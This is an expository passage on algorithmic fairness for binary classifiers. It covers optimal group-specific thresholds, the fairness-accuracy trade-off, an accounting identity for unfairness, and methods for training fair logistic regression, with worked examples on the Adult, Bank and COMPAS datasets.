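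Suppose this rule selects group a more often than group b, and the developer has to narrow the demographic parity gap. The developer can switch some positive predictions in group a to negative, or some negative predictions in group b to positive. Either way, switching the prediction for a person whose η is a distance d from 1/2 loses 2d correct predictions on average. For example, if a person in group a has an η of 0.6, switching the prediction to negative lowers the chance of being right from 60% to 40%, a loss of 0.2.

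Each switch narrows the gap by one divided by the size of that person's group. The cheapest plan starts with the people nearest to 1/2 in both groups and works outwards, keeping the loss per point of gap equal on the two sides. The result is a separate threshold for each group:

Group a: η > 1/2 + t/(2qₐ)

Group b: η > 1/2 − t/(2q_b)

Here qₐ and q_b are the two groups' shares of the population. The number t is zero when there is no constraint and grows as the permitted gap shrinks. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proved that no classifier within the permitted gap is more accurate than this rule. The proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result about maximizing one quantity for a fixed amount of another. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) had already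 shown that the best rule under exact parity uses a separate threshold for each group, but did not give the thresholds' exact form.

The number t is the accuracy lost, in points, by closing the last point of the gap. The next table shows the thresholds at t = 0.02, using the group sizes in Zafar and colleagues' data and assuming that the group with the higher base rate is selected more often.

| Dataset | Group with the higher threshold | Group with the lower threshold |
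|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men, 0.515 | Women, 0.469 |
| Bank | Under 25 or over 60, 0.708 | Aged 25 to 60, 0.489 |
| COMPAS | Black defendants, 0.517 | White defendants, 0.475 |

The smaller group's threshold always moves further. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) explain in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* that smaller shifts preserve more accuracy, so the larger group's threshold should move less because shifting it affects more people. On Bank, the threshold for the few younger and older clients moves about 20 times as far as the threshold for everyone else.

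This group's size also limits how much demographic parity can reduce accuracy on Bank. Closing a 10-point gap by changing predictions only for the 1,978 younger and older clients would affect about 198 people, or 0.5% of the table. Even if all of those predictions had been correct, accuracy would fall by only half a point. A small loss of accuracy on Bank may therefore be due more to the size of the group than to the researcher's method.

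Long objects to the COMPAS thresholds. At t = 0.02, the rule labels a white defendant with a 49% risk as high risk and a Black defendant with a 51% risk as low risk. The rule is the most accurate for the chosen gap, but the theorem does not show that the gap was worth reducing.

A logistic regression can apply such thresholds without extra components if the sensitive attribute is one of its features. Raising the threshold for one group is the same as subtracting a constant from each member's weighted sum, which changes only the weight on the attribute and the constant term. A developer can also make this change after training, as post-processing. But the guarantee applies to true probabilities, and a logistic regression only estimates them. On COMPAS, where a few coarse features give many defendants identical records, the best rule may also have to decide some cases at random to meet the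 target exactly.

Other metrics lead to different thresholds. Under equal opportunity, the size of each shift depends on how many positives a group has rather than its total size. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that under predictive parity, the best rule may select the least promising people in one group. Suppose everyone in group b has a 60% chance of success, while group a contains people with chances of 60% and 90%. Precision in group b is 60%, and the only way to match it in group a is to select the people at 60% and reject those at 90%.

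### Why the first reductions are cheap

The people whose predictions change first are almost coin-flips, so changing them costs almost nothing. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000, and that each has 10 people in every percentage point of probability near 1/2. Moving both thresholds by one point, in opposite directions, changes 20 predictions and narrows the gap by two points. These people are on average half a point from 1/2, so the expected loss is 0.2 correct predictions out of 2,000. Larger shifts cost more per person:

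| Shift in each threshold | Predictions changed | Gap closed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20 | 2 points | 0.01 points |
| 5 points | 100 | 10 points | 0.25 points |
| 10 points | 200 | 20 points | 1.00 point |

The loss in accuracy grows with the square of the gap closed, because the developer has to change more predictions, and their probabilities are further from 1/2. Closing the first half of a 20-point gap lowers accuracy by a quarter of a point, and closing the second half lowers it by another three quarters of a point.

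The exact curve depends on how many people have probabilities near 1/2, but its general shape does not. Zeng and colleagues proved that the lowest possible error is a convex function of the permitted gap, so each further point of reduction in the gap raises the error by at least as much as the one before. This is because classifiers can be mixed. If a coin toss decides, for each person, whether to use the best classifier for a 4-point gap or the best one for an 8-point gap, the error and gap of the mixture are the averages of the two classifiers' errors and gaps. The best classifier for a 6-point gap must be at least as accurate as this mixture, so its error is at most the average of the other two.

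The argument requires a metric that averages in this way, as the differences between groups in selection rates, false positive rates and true positive rates do. The p%-rule does not, because the ratio of two averages is not the average of two ratios. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, caution that their own convexity result does not cover it. Convexity also describes the best possible classifiers, so an experiment with one training method and a finite test set can produce a curve with bumps.

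The COMPAS confusion matrices from the previous section give a rough upper bound on the loss of accuracy from full demographic parity. Relabelling about 571 white defendants from low to high risk would close the model's 27-point gap. If a developer chose them at random, about 32% would have a new arrest, so each change would lose 0.36 correct predictions on average. Overall accuracy would fall by about 3.9 points, compared with the model's 13.8-point gain over the baseline. Choosing the people with predicted probabilities nearest to 1/2, and moving both groups' thresholds, would reduce the loss. Full parity therefore need not remove most of the model's accuracy gain, though few people would want a court to achieve it by labelling 571 more white defendants high risk.

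### When the cost is small

Menon and Williamson relate the loss of accuracy under a fairness constraint to each person's probability of a positive outcome and probability of belonging to a given group. The more closely these two probabilities rise and fall together, the larger the loss tends to be. If the features that predict the outcome carry little information about group membership, the unconstrained classifier may already meet the constraint, in which case imposing it doesn't reduce accuracy.

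Any loss from a fairness constraint comes only from people whose predictions change. Each contributes the distance between their probability of a positive label and the original threshold, or twice that distance when the loss is measured in plain accuracy. The loss is therefore small if the constraint changes few predictions, or if the people it affects were hard to predict.

Both conditions matter. The second fails in one of their examples, where the features determine the outcome with certainty and so nobody is near 1/2. Accuracy then falls at a constant rate as fairness improves, even at the start. On Adult, a model that made no mistakes would have a 20-point gap. Closing that gap with the least loss of accuracy would mean predicting a high income for about 2,900 women who do not have one, which would lower accuracy by 6.5 points. An uncertain model could close the same gap with a smaller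 loss, since some of its changed predictions would be correct. Better prediction can therefore increase the accuracy lost in reaching demographic parity.

### If the classifier may not use the sensitive attribute

The law may prohibit separate thresholds for different groups. Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, note that US lenders generally may not ask for or consider an applicant's race, but must still show that their decisions do not discriminate. A classifier without access to group membership must treat people with identical records the same way, even if they belong to different groups.

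Menon and Williamson derived the best rule for this case too. In effect, the classifier estimates each person's group from the other features and sets a threshold for that person. For the demographic parity gap, this threshold is the average of the two group thresholds, weighted by the person's chance of belonging to each group. With the Adult thresholds in the table above, someone with an estimated 90% chance of being a man would have a threshold of 0.510, and someone with a 10% chance would have a threshold of 0.474.

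This rule misjudges some people. A woman whose job and working hours resemble those of most men in the data faces the higher threshold, even though a positive prediction for her would narrow the gap. At any given gap, the best rule with access to the attribute is at least as accurate as the best rule without it, because a rule with access does not have to use it. The reported loss of accuracy may still be smaller without the attribute, since a model trained without it may start with lower accuracy or a narrower gap.

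A stricter policy removes all information about the group from the features before training. Any classifier then satisfies demographic parity, and the loss of accuracy comes from altering the features. Lazri and colleagues estimated the best achievable accuracy on three public datasets and found that a classifier under fairness constraints could typically keep its accuracy on the altered features. Adult would need substantial alterations, because one column records whether a person is a husband or a wife.

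### An accounting identity

The Kleinberg theorem shows that a calibrated score must be unbalanced when base rates differ, but not by how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) give the amount in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. Their main assumption is global calibration, meaning that 30% of all people with a score of 0.3 turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. The score need not be calibrated within each group.

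They define two summary measures. Imbalance, B, is the difference between the groups' mean scores among people with the same outcome, added up over the two outcomes. Miscalibration, C, is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score, added up over all scores. Each term in these sums has a weight, which is the share of the population at that outcome or score times g(1 − g), where g is the first group's share of those people. The weight is largest where both groups are well represented and zero where only one is present. The identity is

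B + C = MSE × [P(z = 1 | y = 1) − P(z = 1 | y = 0)]

where z is 1 for members of the first group and MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (y − s)² for outcome y and score s. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. The term in square brackets is the first group's share of people with a positive outcome minus its share of people with a negative one. Call it Δ.

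The proof relies on covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. When a population is divided into slices, the total covariance equals the average covariance within slices plus the covariance of the slice averages. With the weights above, C is the average covariance of outcome and group among people with the same score, and B is the average covariance of score and group among people with the same outcome. The proof has four steps.

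1. Slice the population by score. Global calibration makes the average outcome in each slice equal to the score, so Cov(y, z) = C + Cov(s, z).
2. Slice it by outcome. There are only two slices, so Cov(s, z) = B + V(m₁ − m₀)Δ, where V is the variance of y, and m₁ and m₀ are the mean scores of people with positive and negative outcomes.
3. Because y is binary, Cov(y, z) = VΔ. Combining the three equations gives B + C = V(1 − m₁ + m₀)Δ.
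4. For a globally calibrated score, m₁ − m₀ equals Var(s)/V and the mean squared error equals V − Var(s). The factor V(1 − m₁ + m₀) is therefore the mean squared error.

The bracket in the third step also appeared in the proof of the Kleinberg theorem. That theorem follows from the identity, because if B and C are both zero, either the error is zero or the base rates are equal (Δ = 0).

On COMPAS, Black defendants make up 66.9% of people with a new arrest and 54.2% of people without one, so Δ is 0.127. Elzayn and Goldin give no squared error for COMPAS in their text, but 0.21 is a reasonable assumption, compared with 0.249 if everyone were given the overall base rate of 0.47 as their score. The budget is then 0.127 × 0.21, or about 0.027.

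That number is easier to interpret as gaps between Black and white defendants. If the score is calibrated within both groups, the whole total comes from imbalance. The weights on imbalance add up to about 0.24, so among people with the same outcome, Black defendants' mean scores must be about 11 points higher than white defendants'. If the score is balanced, the whole total comes from miscalibration, and among people with the same score, Black defendants' rearrest rate must be at least 11 points higher on average. A developer can also divide the total between imbalance and miscalibration.

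The identity has a version for yes-or-no predictions, which can be checked against the confusion matrices for Zafar and colleagues' model. The budget is 0.028. Differences in what a high-risk or low-risk prediction means in each group account for 0.010 of it. Gaps in true and false positive rates account for the other 0.018, so by this measure nearly two-thirds of the model's unfairness is of the kind ProPublica reported.

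### Accuracy and fairness as complements

For a given population and label, Δ is fixed, so the budget can shrink only if the squared error does. Elzayn and Goldin therefore call accuracy and fairness complements. A change that does not affect the error can only move unfairness from one measure to the other, and a change that raises the error increases the budget. The same pattern appears in their experiments.

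This is compatible with the group thresholds, which showed that closing a gap lowers accuracy. Both results hold when every COMPAS defendant gets a score of 0.47. This constant score has no gap in selection rates, error rates or mean scores, but it loses the model's whole accuracy gain. It is also globally calibrated, and its budget is 0.032, up from 0.027. All of that budget is miscalibration, since the same score goes with a rearrest rate of 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. For a developer who cares only about equal selection rates or equal error rates, the constant score trades accuracy for fairness, but for one who adds up imbalance and miscalibration, it is worse on both.

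A perfect model of Adult has zero squared error and a budget of zero, but its selection rate is still 20 percentage points higher for men than for women. Demographic parity is not part of the identity, so we can't infer from the identity that a more accurate model will come closer to parity.

The name "total unfairness" also overstates what the left-hand side measures. Its terms have signs, so two large gaps that disadvantage different groups can cancel and leave a total near zero. The weights come from the algebra, not from any judgment about which gap does more harm. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge both points and call the identity descriptive. It is most useful for testing a claim that a method reduces one kind of unfairness without increasing another, because it shows where to look for the increase. Like the threshold results, the identity assumes that the recorded labels are correct.

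The link between accuracy and the budget also depends on the outcome being binary. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the score indicates only whether it falls in the upper or lower half. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, and within each half, membership is unrelated to the outcome. The score is both calibrated and balanced, even though it is imperfect and the groups' average outcomes are 0.70 and 0.30. On Adult, part of the conflict between metrics may therefore come from reducing income to two classes.

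## How logistic regression is trained under a fairness constraint

Finding the best group thresholds requires knowing everyone's true probability of a positive outcome. In practice a developer has only a table of data, and must use it to find weights θ that predict well and treat the groups alike. One way is to minimise the log loss subject to the p%-rule, but Zafar and colleagues explain why this is hard and propose a substitute for the rule.

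### Why the p%-rule is hard to train on

A person's raw score is θᵀx, the weighted sum before the model converts it to a probability. Suppose the raw scores are 5, 1 and 1 in one group and 5, −1 and −1 in another. Adding 2 to the constant term makes all six scores positive, so both groups have a positive prediction rate of 100%. Subtracting 2 leaves one positive score in each group, so both rates are 33%. Both models satisfy the p%-rule perfectly. The original model, which is halfway between them, fails the rule because its rates are 100% and 33%.

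In a convex problem, any point between two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. The p%-rule lacks this property, so the acceptable weights may form several separate regions, and finding the best weights in one region does not rule out better ones in another.

The rule also gives a solver little guidance on how to adjust the weights. The two rates change only when someone crosses the decision boundary, so a small change in the weights, in any direction, usually leaves both rates the same.

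### Decision boundary covariance

Zafar and colleagues replace the rule with the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the signed distance to the decision boundary:

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ

On Adult, if zᵢ is 1 for men and 0 for women, z̄ is the share of men, and the covariance is positive if men tend to have higher raw scores than women. Strictly, the distance to the boundary is θᵀx divided by the length of θ. Leaving out the division keeps the formula linear in the weights, and therefore convex, but halving every weight then halves the covariance without changing any decisions.

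With two groups, the covariance is just a rescaled difference in means. Let N₁ and N₀ be the group sizes, so that z̄ = N₁/N. Each member of the first group contributes N₀/N times their raw score to the sum, and each member of the second contributes −N₁/N times theirs. Adding these up and dividing by N gives

covariance = (N₀N₁/N²) × (mean raw score in group 1 − mean raw score in group 0)

The factor in front depends on how evenly the data is split between the groups, and is 0.22 on Adult, 0.24 on COMPAS and 0.046 on Bank. A covariance limit of 0.01 therefore allows the groups' mean raw scores to differ by about 0.05 on Adult and 0.04 on COMPAS, but by 0.22 on Bank. This makes the limit about five times looser on Bank, so covariance limits are not comparable across datasets.

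The covariance can also be written as the sum of each feature's weight times that feature's covariance with the sensitive attribute. A feature with the same mean in both groups adds nothing, whatever its weight. A model can also reach zero covariance if a feature that favours men offsets another that favours women.

### The constrained problem

Training then means solving

minimise −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

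subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ ≤ c

The developer chooses the threshold c, usually as a fraction of the unconstrained model's covariance. At a fraction of 1 the constraint has no effect, and at 0 the groups' mean raw scores must be equal. If there are several sensitive attributes, or one with several categories, the developer adds a pair of limits for each attribute or category. Zafar and colleagues leave the sensitive attribute out of x, so the model needs it only during training.

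A fairness constraint that binds has the same effect on training as changing the labels. For each person, the log loss is log(1 + e^s) − ys, where s is the raw score and y is the label, 0 or 1. The constraint adds a multiple of (zᵢ − z̄)s to this loss. If the multiple is 0.2 on Adult, the model trains as if every man's label were 0.065 lower and every woman's 0.135 higher. These changes sum to zero over the training data, so if the model has a constant term, its average predicted probability on that data stays at the base rate of 24.8%.

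The problem is convex, so a solver can find the best weights for any c. *Holistic Generalized Linear Models* (Schwendinger, Schwendinger and Vana, 2022) describes an R package that finds these weights using solvers that check whether the solution is optimal.

Training under a fairness constraint selects the model with the lowest log loss on the training data among those that satisfy the constraint, which may not be the model with the highest accuracy on new people. If the constraint lowers the predicted probability of a person's true outcome from 0.90 to 0.60, that person's log loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51 but the prediction is still right. If it lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss rises only from 0.67 to 0.71 but the prediction is now wrong. Accuracy can therefore fall by much more or much less than the change in log loss would suggest, and on a test set it can even rise.

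### Setting a loss budget

A developer can also reverse the problem and ask for the smallest disparity at an acceptable loss:

minimise |(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ|

subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*)

Here θ* denotes the unconstrained model's weights, and γ is the loss budget, so a γ of 0.05 allows the training loss to rise by 5%. Zafar and colleagues designed this version for an employer who defends a disparity on grounds of business necessity and so needs to keep the disparity as small as the required performance allows.

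Setting the loss budget γ to 0, which has been suggested as a way to get maximum fairness with no increase in loss, normally just returns the unconstrained model, because logistic regression normally has only one set of weights with the minimum loss. A small budget above zero can reduce the covariance substantially, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Cutting a small budget to a quarter of its size still leaves about half the reduction in covariance.

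A third version limits each person's loss separately, with Lᵢ(θ) ≤ (1 + γᵢ) Lᵢ(θ*). If the original model gave someone's true outcome a probability of 0.80 and γᵢ is 0.5, the new model must give that outcome a probability of at least 0.72. This addresses a practical objection to fairness constraints, that they can narrow a gap by taking positive predictions away from people who had them. A bank looking for subscribers, for example, would rather add new candidates than drop good ones.

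Setting γᵢ to zero stops a person's probability of a positive prediction from falling only if their recorded label is positive, because Lᵢ depends on the probability of the recorded label. For someone with a negative label, the same limit would stop the probability of a positive prediction from rising. Zafar and colleagues describe the first effect without limiting it to people with positive labels. In their experiments, they used a more direct condition, requiring the raw scores of the people they wanted to protect to stay positive. This condition is linear, so the problem remains convex, but it protects only people in the training data, not new applicants.

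### Equal means, unequal decisions

Equal mean raw scores do not guarantee equal rates of positive predictions, as two groups of four people show.

| | Raw scores | Mean | Positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0 | 25% |
| Group b | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 | 75% |

The covariance is zero, so this model satisfies the constraint for every c. But its demographic parity gap is 50 points, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.33. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020) found in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that many of the simplified constraints then in use had this weakness, so a model could satisfy the constraint and still be "surprisingly unfair".

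The problem also arises with more ordinary scores. Suppose the raw scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a mean of −1, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The model predicts positive for scores above zero, so the rate of positive predictions is 16% in the first group and 31% in the second. Equal means do not guarantee equal rates when the distributions differ in shape or spread.

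The covariance can also be large when the groups' rates are equal. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives one example in which the substitute measure shows no gap but the real gap is 25 points, and another in which the substitute shows a gap of 0.5 but the real gap is zero. The second example contradicts a remark by Zafar and colleagues that equal rates imply a covariance near zero in a large enough dataset. In such a case, the constraint would lower the model's accuracy even though there was no disparity to correct.

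On Adult, Schwendinger and colleagues forced the covariance to zero for all six combinations of sex and three race categories. The rate of positive predictions for everyone else was still only about 0.6 of the rate for white men, well short of four-fifths. Zafar and colleagues, however, found on Adult and Bank that lower covariance went with a higher p%, and that zero covariance corresponded to equal rates on the training data. Their study compared men with women and used different features, so the two results are compatible. As they acknowledge, the link between covariance and the p%-rule is empirical and depends on the classifier and the data. Anyone using the method has to measure the actual rates afterwards.

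*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the problem to people far from the decision boundary. A surrogate function is a smooth function that replaces the yes-or-no step from a raw score to a decision. The covariance in effect uses the raw score itself as the surrogate, so someone with a raw score of 50 counts 50 times as much as someone with a score of 1, although each receives one positive prediction. In a group of 100, that one person raises the mean score by half a point. The constraint may then lower the other 99 scores by about half a point each, moving some of those people across the boundary.

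Yao and colleagues classed more than 5% of people on Adult and COMPAS, and under 1% on Bank, as unusually far from the decision boundary. Nearly all of them had positive predictions. A feature such as capital gains, which is zero for most people on Adult and very large for a few, can produce these extreme scores. The scores can also make the covariance change noticeably depending on which of those people are in the training sample.

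### Repairing the substitute

One fix is to use a surrogate that stays between 0 and 1. Yao and colleagues use σ(ws), where σ is the S-shaped curve that logistic regression uses to turn a raw score s into a probability, and w sets its steepness. For the eight people in the table above, the true gap is 50 points. The covariance shows no gap, the ordinary curve (w = 1) shows 12 points, and a steeper curve (w = 5) shows 49.

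A bounded curve can also guarantee a limit on the real gap between groups. If the curve is within 0.05 of the true decision for everyone, each group's average is within 5 percentage points of its real rate, so a measured gap of at most 2 points means a real gap of at most 12. People near the boundary weaken this guarantee because the curve there is close to one half, far from both 0 and 1.

The drawback is that the constraint is no longer convex. A very steep curve is also almost flat away from the boundary, so its gradient there gives the optimizer little guidance, the same problem that made the p%-rule hard to use. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar compromise with a hyperbolic tangent set to zero for all negative raw scores. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth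 Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) also gives up convexity to match the real metric more closely.

Zhang and colleagues keep the problem convex by using two surrogates for the gap. Limiting the gap requires both an upper and a lower limit. They apply the upper limit to a convex function and the lower limit to a concave one, which makes both constraints convex. They also calculate how far the real gap can be from the surrogates, so a developer can set surrogate limits tight enough to guarantee that the real gap stays within its target.

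Lohaus and colleagues add a convex surrogate for the disparity to the loss as a penalty and adjust its weight. Padh and colleagues explain that the disparity changes continuously with this weight, so a binary search can find a value that gives a provably fair classifier. The surrogate does not have to be accurate, because it only needs to move the model in the right direction while the developer checks the actual disparity. Padh and colleagues object that the proof requires strong conditions on the classifier.

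Yao and colleagues also propose keeping a simple surrogate but multiplying it by a correction factor for one group. After each round of training, they reset the factor so that the surrogate gap equals the real gap for the current model, and train again until the factor settles. This works best for unbounded surrogates such as the covariance. It cannot fix the example in the table because both means there are zero, so multiplying by a factor changes nothing.

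### Extending the constraint to error rates

To equalise error rates, Zafar and colleagues compare the distances of misclassified people only. For false positives, they replace the raw score with

g = min(0, −θᵀx) for people with a negative label, and 0 for everyone else

A correctly classified person contributes zero, and a false positive contributes the negative of their distance past the boundary. The constraint on false negatives uses g = min(0, θᵀx) for people with a positive label. A developer who wants equalized odds applies both constraints.

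The raw score is linear in the weights, but g is concave, so the constraint is no longer convex. The covariance multiplies g by a positive number for one group and a negative number for the other, which makes the second group's terms convex. The constraint is therefore the sum of a concave function and a convex one, which in general is neither convex nor concave.

Zafar and colleagues solve this problem with a heuristic called disciplined convex-concave programming. It starts from some set of weights, replaces the concave part of each constraint with a linear approximation, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new weights. The final solution may depend on the starting weights and may not be the best one. Some of the accuracy lost under an error-rate constraint may therefore be due to the solver, whereas under the original covariance constraint a solver can find the true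 minimum of the loss.

The formula is also flawed when base rates differ, because it averages g over everyone in a group, while the denominator of the false positive rate includes only people with a negative outcome. On COMPAS, people with a negative outcome make up 47.7% of Black defendants and 60.9% of white defendants. If false positives in both groups are equally far past the boundary on average, a covariance of zero leaves the false positive rate 28% higher for Black defendants, for example 25.6% against 20%. Yao and colleagues derive a form of the covariance that fits error rates better.

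### The prejudice remover

An older method adds a penalty to the loss instead of a constraint. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues designed it for logistic regression and called it the prejudice remover. It minimises the log loss plus k times

R = Σᵢ Σ_y p(y | xᵢ, zᵢ) ln [P̂(y | zᵢ) / P̂(y)]

together with a standard penalty on large weights. P̂(y | z) is the model's average probability of outcome y in group z, and P̂(y) is the average over everyone. If the two groups have the same average, the logarithm is zero and so is R. Divided by the number of people, R is the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other.

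On COMPAS, the unconstrained model's average probabilities are 0.52 for Black defendants and 0.39 for white ones, which gives an R of about 0.008 per person. Predicting the overall base rate for everyone gives a log loss of 0.69 per person, whereas R is much smaller, so the weight k has to be large to have much effect. R also shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, so halving the gap removes three quarters of the penalty. Narrowing the gap further then reduces the penalty by less and less, so some of the gap usually remains.

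Because R uses probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, people far from the boundary have little influence on it. In the table of eight people, R would detect the 12-point difference in average probability, which the covariance misses entirely, but it would still understate the 50-point gap in decisions. R also makes the training problem non-convex.

The method fits separate weights for each group, so it needs the sensitive attribute at prediction time. Zafar and colleagues object that this is disparate treatment, since two people whose records differ only in sex or race can get different decisions.

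### The reductions approach

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that measures the fairness gap in the classifier's actual decisions, rather than through a surrogate, and adjusts the weight of each training example in response. The method works with any learner that accepts weighted examples, including logistic regression.

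If the current model predicts high incomes for too many men on Adult, the method adds a penalty to every positive prediction for a man and subtracts one from every positive prediction for a woman. The two adjustments must balance when multiplied by the group sizes, so adding 0.10 for men means subtracting 0.21 for women. Each wrong prediction also adds a penalty of 1. Each person's training label is the prediction with the lower total penalty, and their weight is the difference between the two totals.

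| | Cost of predicting low income | Cost of predicting high income | Label used | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, high income | 1 | 0.10 | High | 0.90 |
| Man, low income | 0 | 1.10 | Low | 1.10 |
| Woman, high income | 1 | −0.21 | High | 1.21 |
| Woman, low income | 0 | 0.79 | Low | 0.79 |

If the method reduced the loss for predicting a high income by more than 1 for women, that prediction would have the lower loss even for a woman with a low income, and the method would switch her label to high income.

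These costs agree with the theory of group thresholds. With known probabilities, the cheapest rule under them predicts a high income for men above 0.55 and for women above 0.40, which is the pair of thresholds that the formula for the most accurate fair classifier gives at t = 0.0675. The reductions approach finds the right surcharge by repeated training:

1. Train a classifier on the weighted data.
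2. Measure how far its decisions break each fairness limit.
3. Raise the surcharges for the limits it breaks, lower the others, and train again.
4. Stop when the average of all the classifiers so far is close enough to the best trade-off.

Agarwal and colleagues analyse this as a game in which one player picks the classifier to minimise total cost and the other sets the surcharges to maximise it. The players' average choices converge to an equilibrium. The resulting classifier uses one of the trained models, chosen at random, for each prediction. Two people with identical records can therefore get different decisions by chance, which would be hard to defend in a bail hearing.

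When randomness is unacceptable, Agarwal and colleagues offer a grid search, which trains one model for each of many levels of the fairness penalty and lets the developer choose one. With two groups, the search covers one number for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it covers three and six, which they think takes too much computation. *FIFA* (2022) adds that grid search suits large models better, because the randomised version must store every model it trained. This storage hardly matters for logistic regression, since each model is only a list of weights.

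The method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, among other metrics. It cannot handle predictive parity or calibration, because those metrics group people by the prediction, which changes as the model changes. It needs the sensitive attribute for training but not for prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the final classifier's error is close to the lowest possible under the fairness limits, and that any remaining violation shrinks as the groups get larger. For demographic parity, the sampling part of that violation is inversely proportional to the square root of group size. On Bank, this part could therefore be about 4.5 times as large for the younger and older clients as for everyone else. The proof assumes a learner that minimises the weighted number of mistakes. Logistic regression minimises weighted log loss instead, so the guarantee of near-minimal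 error does not strictly apply.

The limit that a developer sets applies to the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate. The gap between two groups can therefore be up to twice the limit, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, notes for one software version. It can reach twice the limit only when the groups are equal in size. A limit of 2 points allows a gap of 3.0 points on Adult and 3.3 on COMPAS, but only 2.1 on Bank, where the larger group almost entirely determines the overall rate. Under this method, a fixed limit is therefore strictest on Bank, where a fixed covariance threshold is loosest.

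### Many features and an unrecorded attribute

All these methods require each person's group label during training. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, consider data that lacks the sensitive attribute and may have more features than people. Generalised linear models include logistic and ordinary linear regression.

The method first estimates the probability that each person belongs to each group. It assumes that some features are distributed differently in each group and fits a mixture of those distributions. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating each person's membership probabilities and updating each group's distribution to match. For example, a person might be assigned an 80% probability of belonging to one group and a 20% probability of belonging to the other.

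The second stage removes group differences from the features. It predicts each feature from the membership probabilities and keeps only the residual, the part the probabilities do not explain. Each residual has zero covariance with the estimated membership, so any model that uses only the residuals meets the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues at c = 0, at least for the estimated groups. The method also shares that constraint's weakness, since equal means do not ensure equal decisions.

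The third stage fits a logistic regression to the residuals and the membership probabilities, with a penalty on the link between predicted probability and membership. If there were two groups and membership were certain, this penalty would be proportional to the gap between the groups' mean predicted probabilities. It uses bounded probabilities, as the prejudice remover does, so extreme raw scores have little effect. The penalty shrinks in proportion to the gap, whereas the prejudice remover's shrinks with the square of the gap, so it keeps reducing the gap until the gap is almost closed. When there are many features, the method also selects variables with a procedure called SEMMS, which sets most weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of features that a person can inspect.

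The first stage, which estimates the hidden groups with a mixture model, is the least reliable. Two hidden groups cannot be identified from a single yes-or-no feature, because the mixture has three unknown quantities and the data determine only one. At least three such features are needed, and even three may not be enough. The groups the mixture finds also may not correspond to sex or race. In classification, Lin and Booth can choose among candidate features by selecting the one whose estimated groups differ least in average outcome. This could favour a grouping that shows little disparity because it has little to do with the real groups.

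Their formulas also show that the better a feature identifies people's groups, the more accuracy the model loses when the group difference is removed from that feature. For example, if two groups are the same size and the feature has a bell-shaped distribution in each, the group means must be 3.3 standard deviations apart for the feature to identify the right group 95% of the time. In linear regression, removing that difference would also remove 73% of the variation in the outcome that the feature explains. If the means were one standard deviation apart, the loss would be only 20%, but the feature would identify the right group just 69% of the time.

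## What constrained logistic regression costs on Adult, Bank and COMPAS

Fairness constraints have usually lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on Adult, Bank and COMPAS by less than two percentage points, although the strongest constraints on COMPAS have lowered it by as much as 9.5 points. Losses are easier to compare across datasets as shares of the model's gain over the majority-class baseline, because one point is a much larger share of that gain on Bank than on COMPAS.

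### Who gained and who lost on Adult and Bank

Zafar and colleagues ran the original experiments on Adult and Bank in 2017. They split each dataset at random five times, trained on 70% of the rows, tested on the other 30% and averaged the results. They applied the constraint to sex on Adult and to being aged 25 to 60 on Bank, and did not let the model use either as a feature. They tightened the covariance threshold in steps and recorded accuracy and the p%-rule at each step. They plotted the results without giving exact accuracies and said only that the loss of accuracy was often small.

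They also report whose predictions changed. Under the constraint, some men in Adult lost a prediction of high income and some women gained one. In Bank, clients under 25 or over 60, who subscribe more often, lost positive predictions, while clients aged 25 to 60 gained none. This is known as levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-off group does worse and nobody in the other group benefits.

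Group sizes explain much of the difference. On Bank, closing the gap by adding positive predictions for clients aged 25 to 60 would require changing about 20 times as many predictions as removing them from younger and older clients. On Adult, men outnumber women by only two to one, so the plan that loses the least accuracy changes predictions for both.

Accuracy doesn't reflect most of the bank's loss from levelling down. The younger and older clients make up 4.8% of the dataset but 14.4% of the subscribers. Suppose the constraint removes positive predictions from 100 of them, each with a 55% chance of subscribing. About 55 correct predictions become wrong and 45 wrong ones become correct, a net loss of 10, which lowers accuracy on the full dataset by 0.02 percentage points. The bank makes 100 fewer phone calls but could lose about 55 deposits.

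Zafar and colleagues also tested a version of their method that protects the better-off group's existing positive predictions in the training data. On both datasets, these models reached equal rates by adding positive predictions in both groups, and they were less accurate at the same p%. The small loss of accuracy on Bank therefore depended partly on the model being allowed to level down. A lender whose model levelled down would refuse some younger and older applicants it would otherwise have approved, without approving anyone new.

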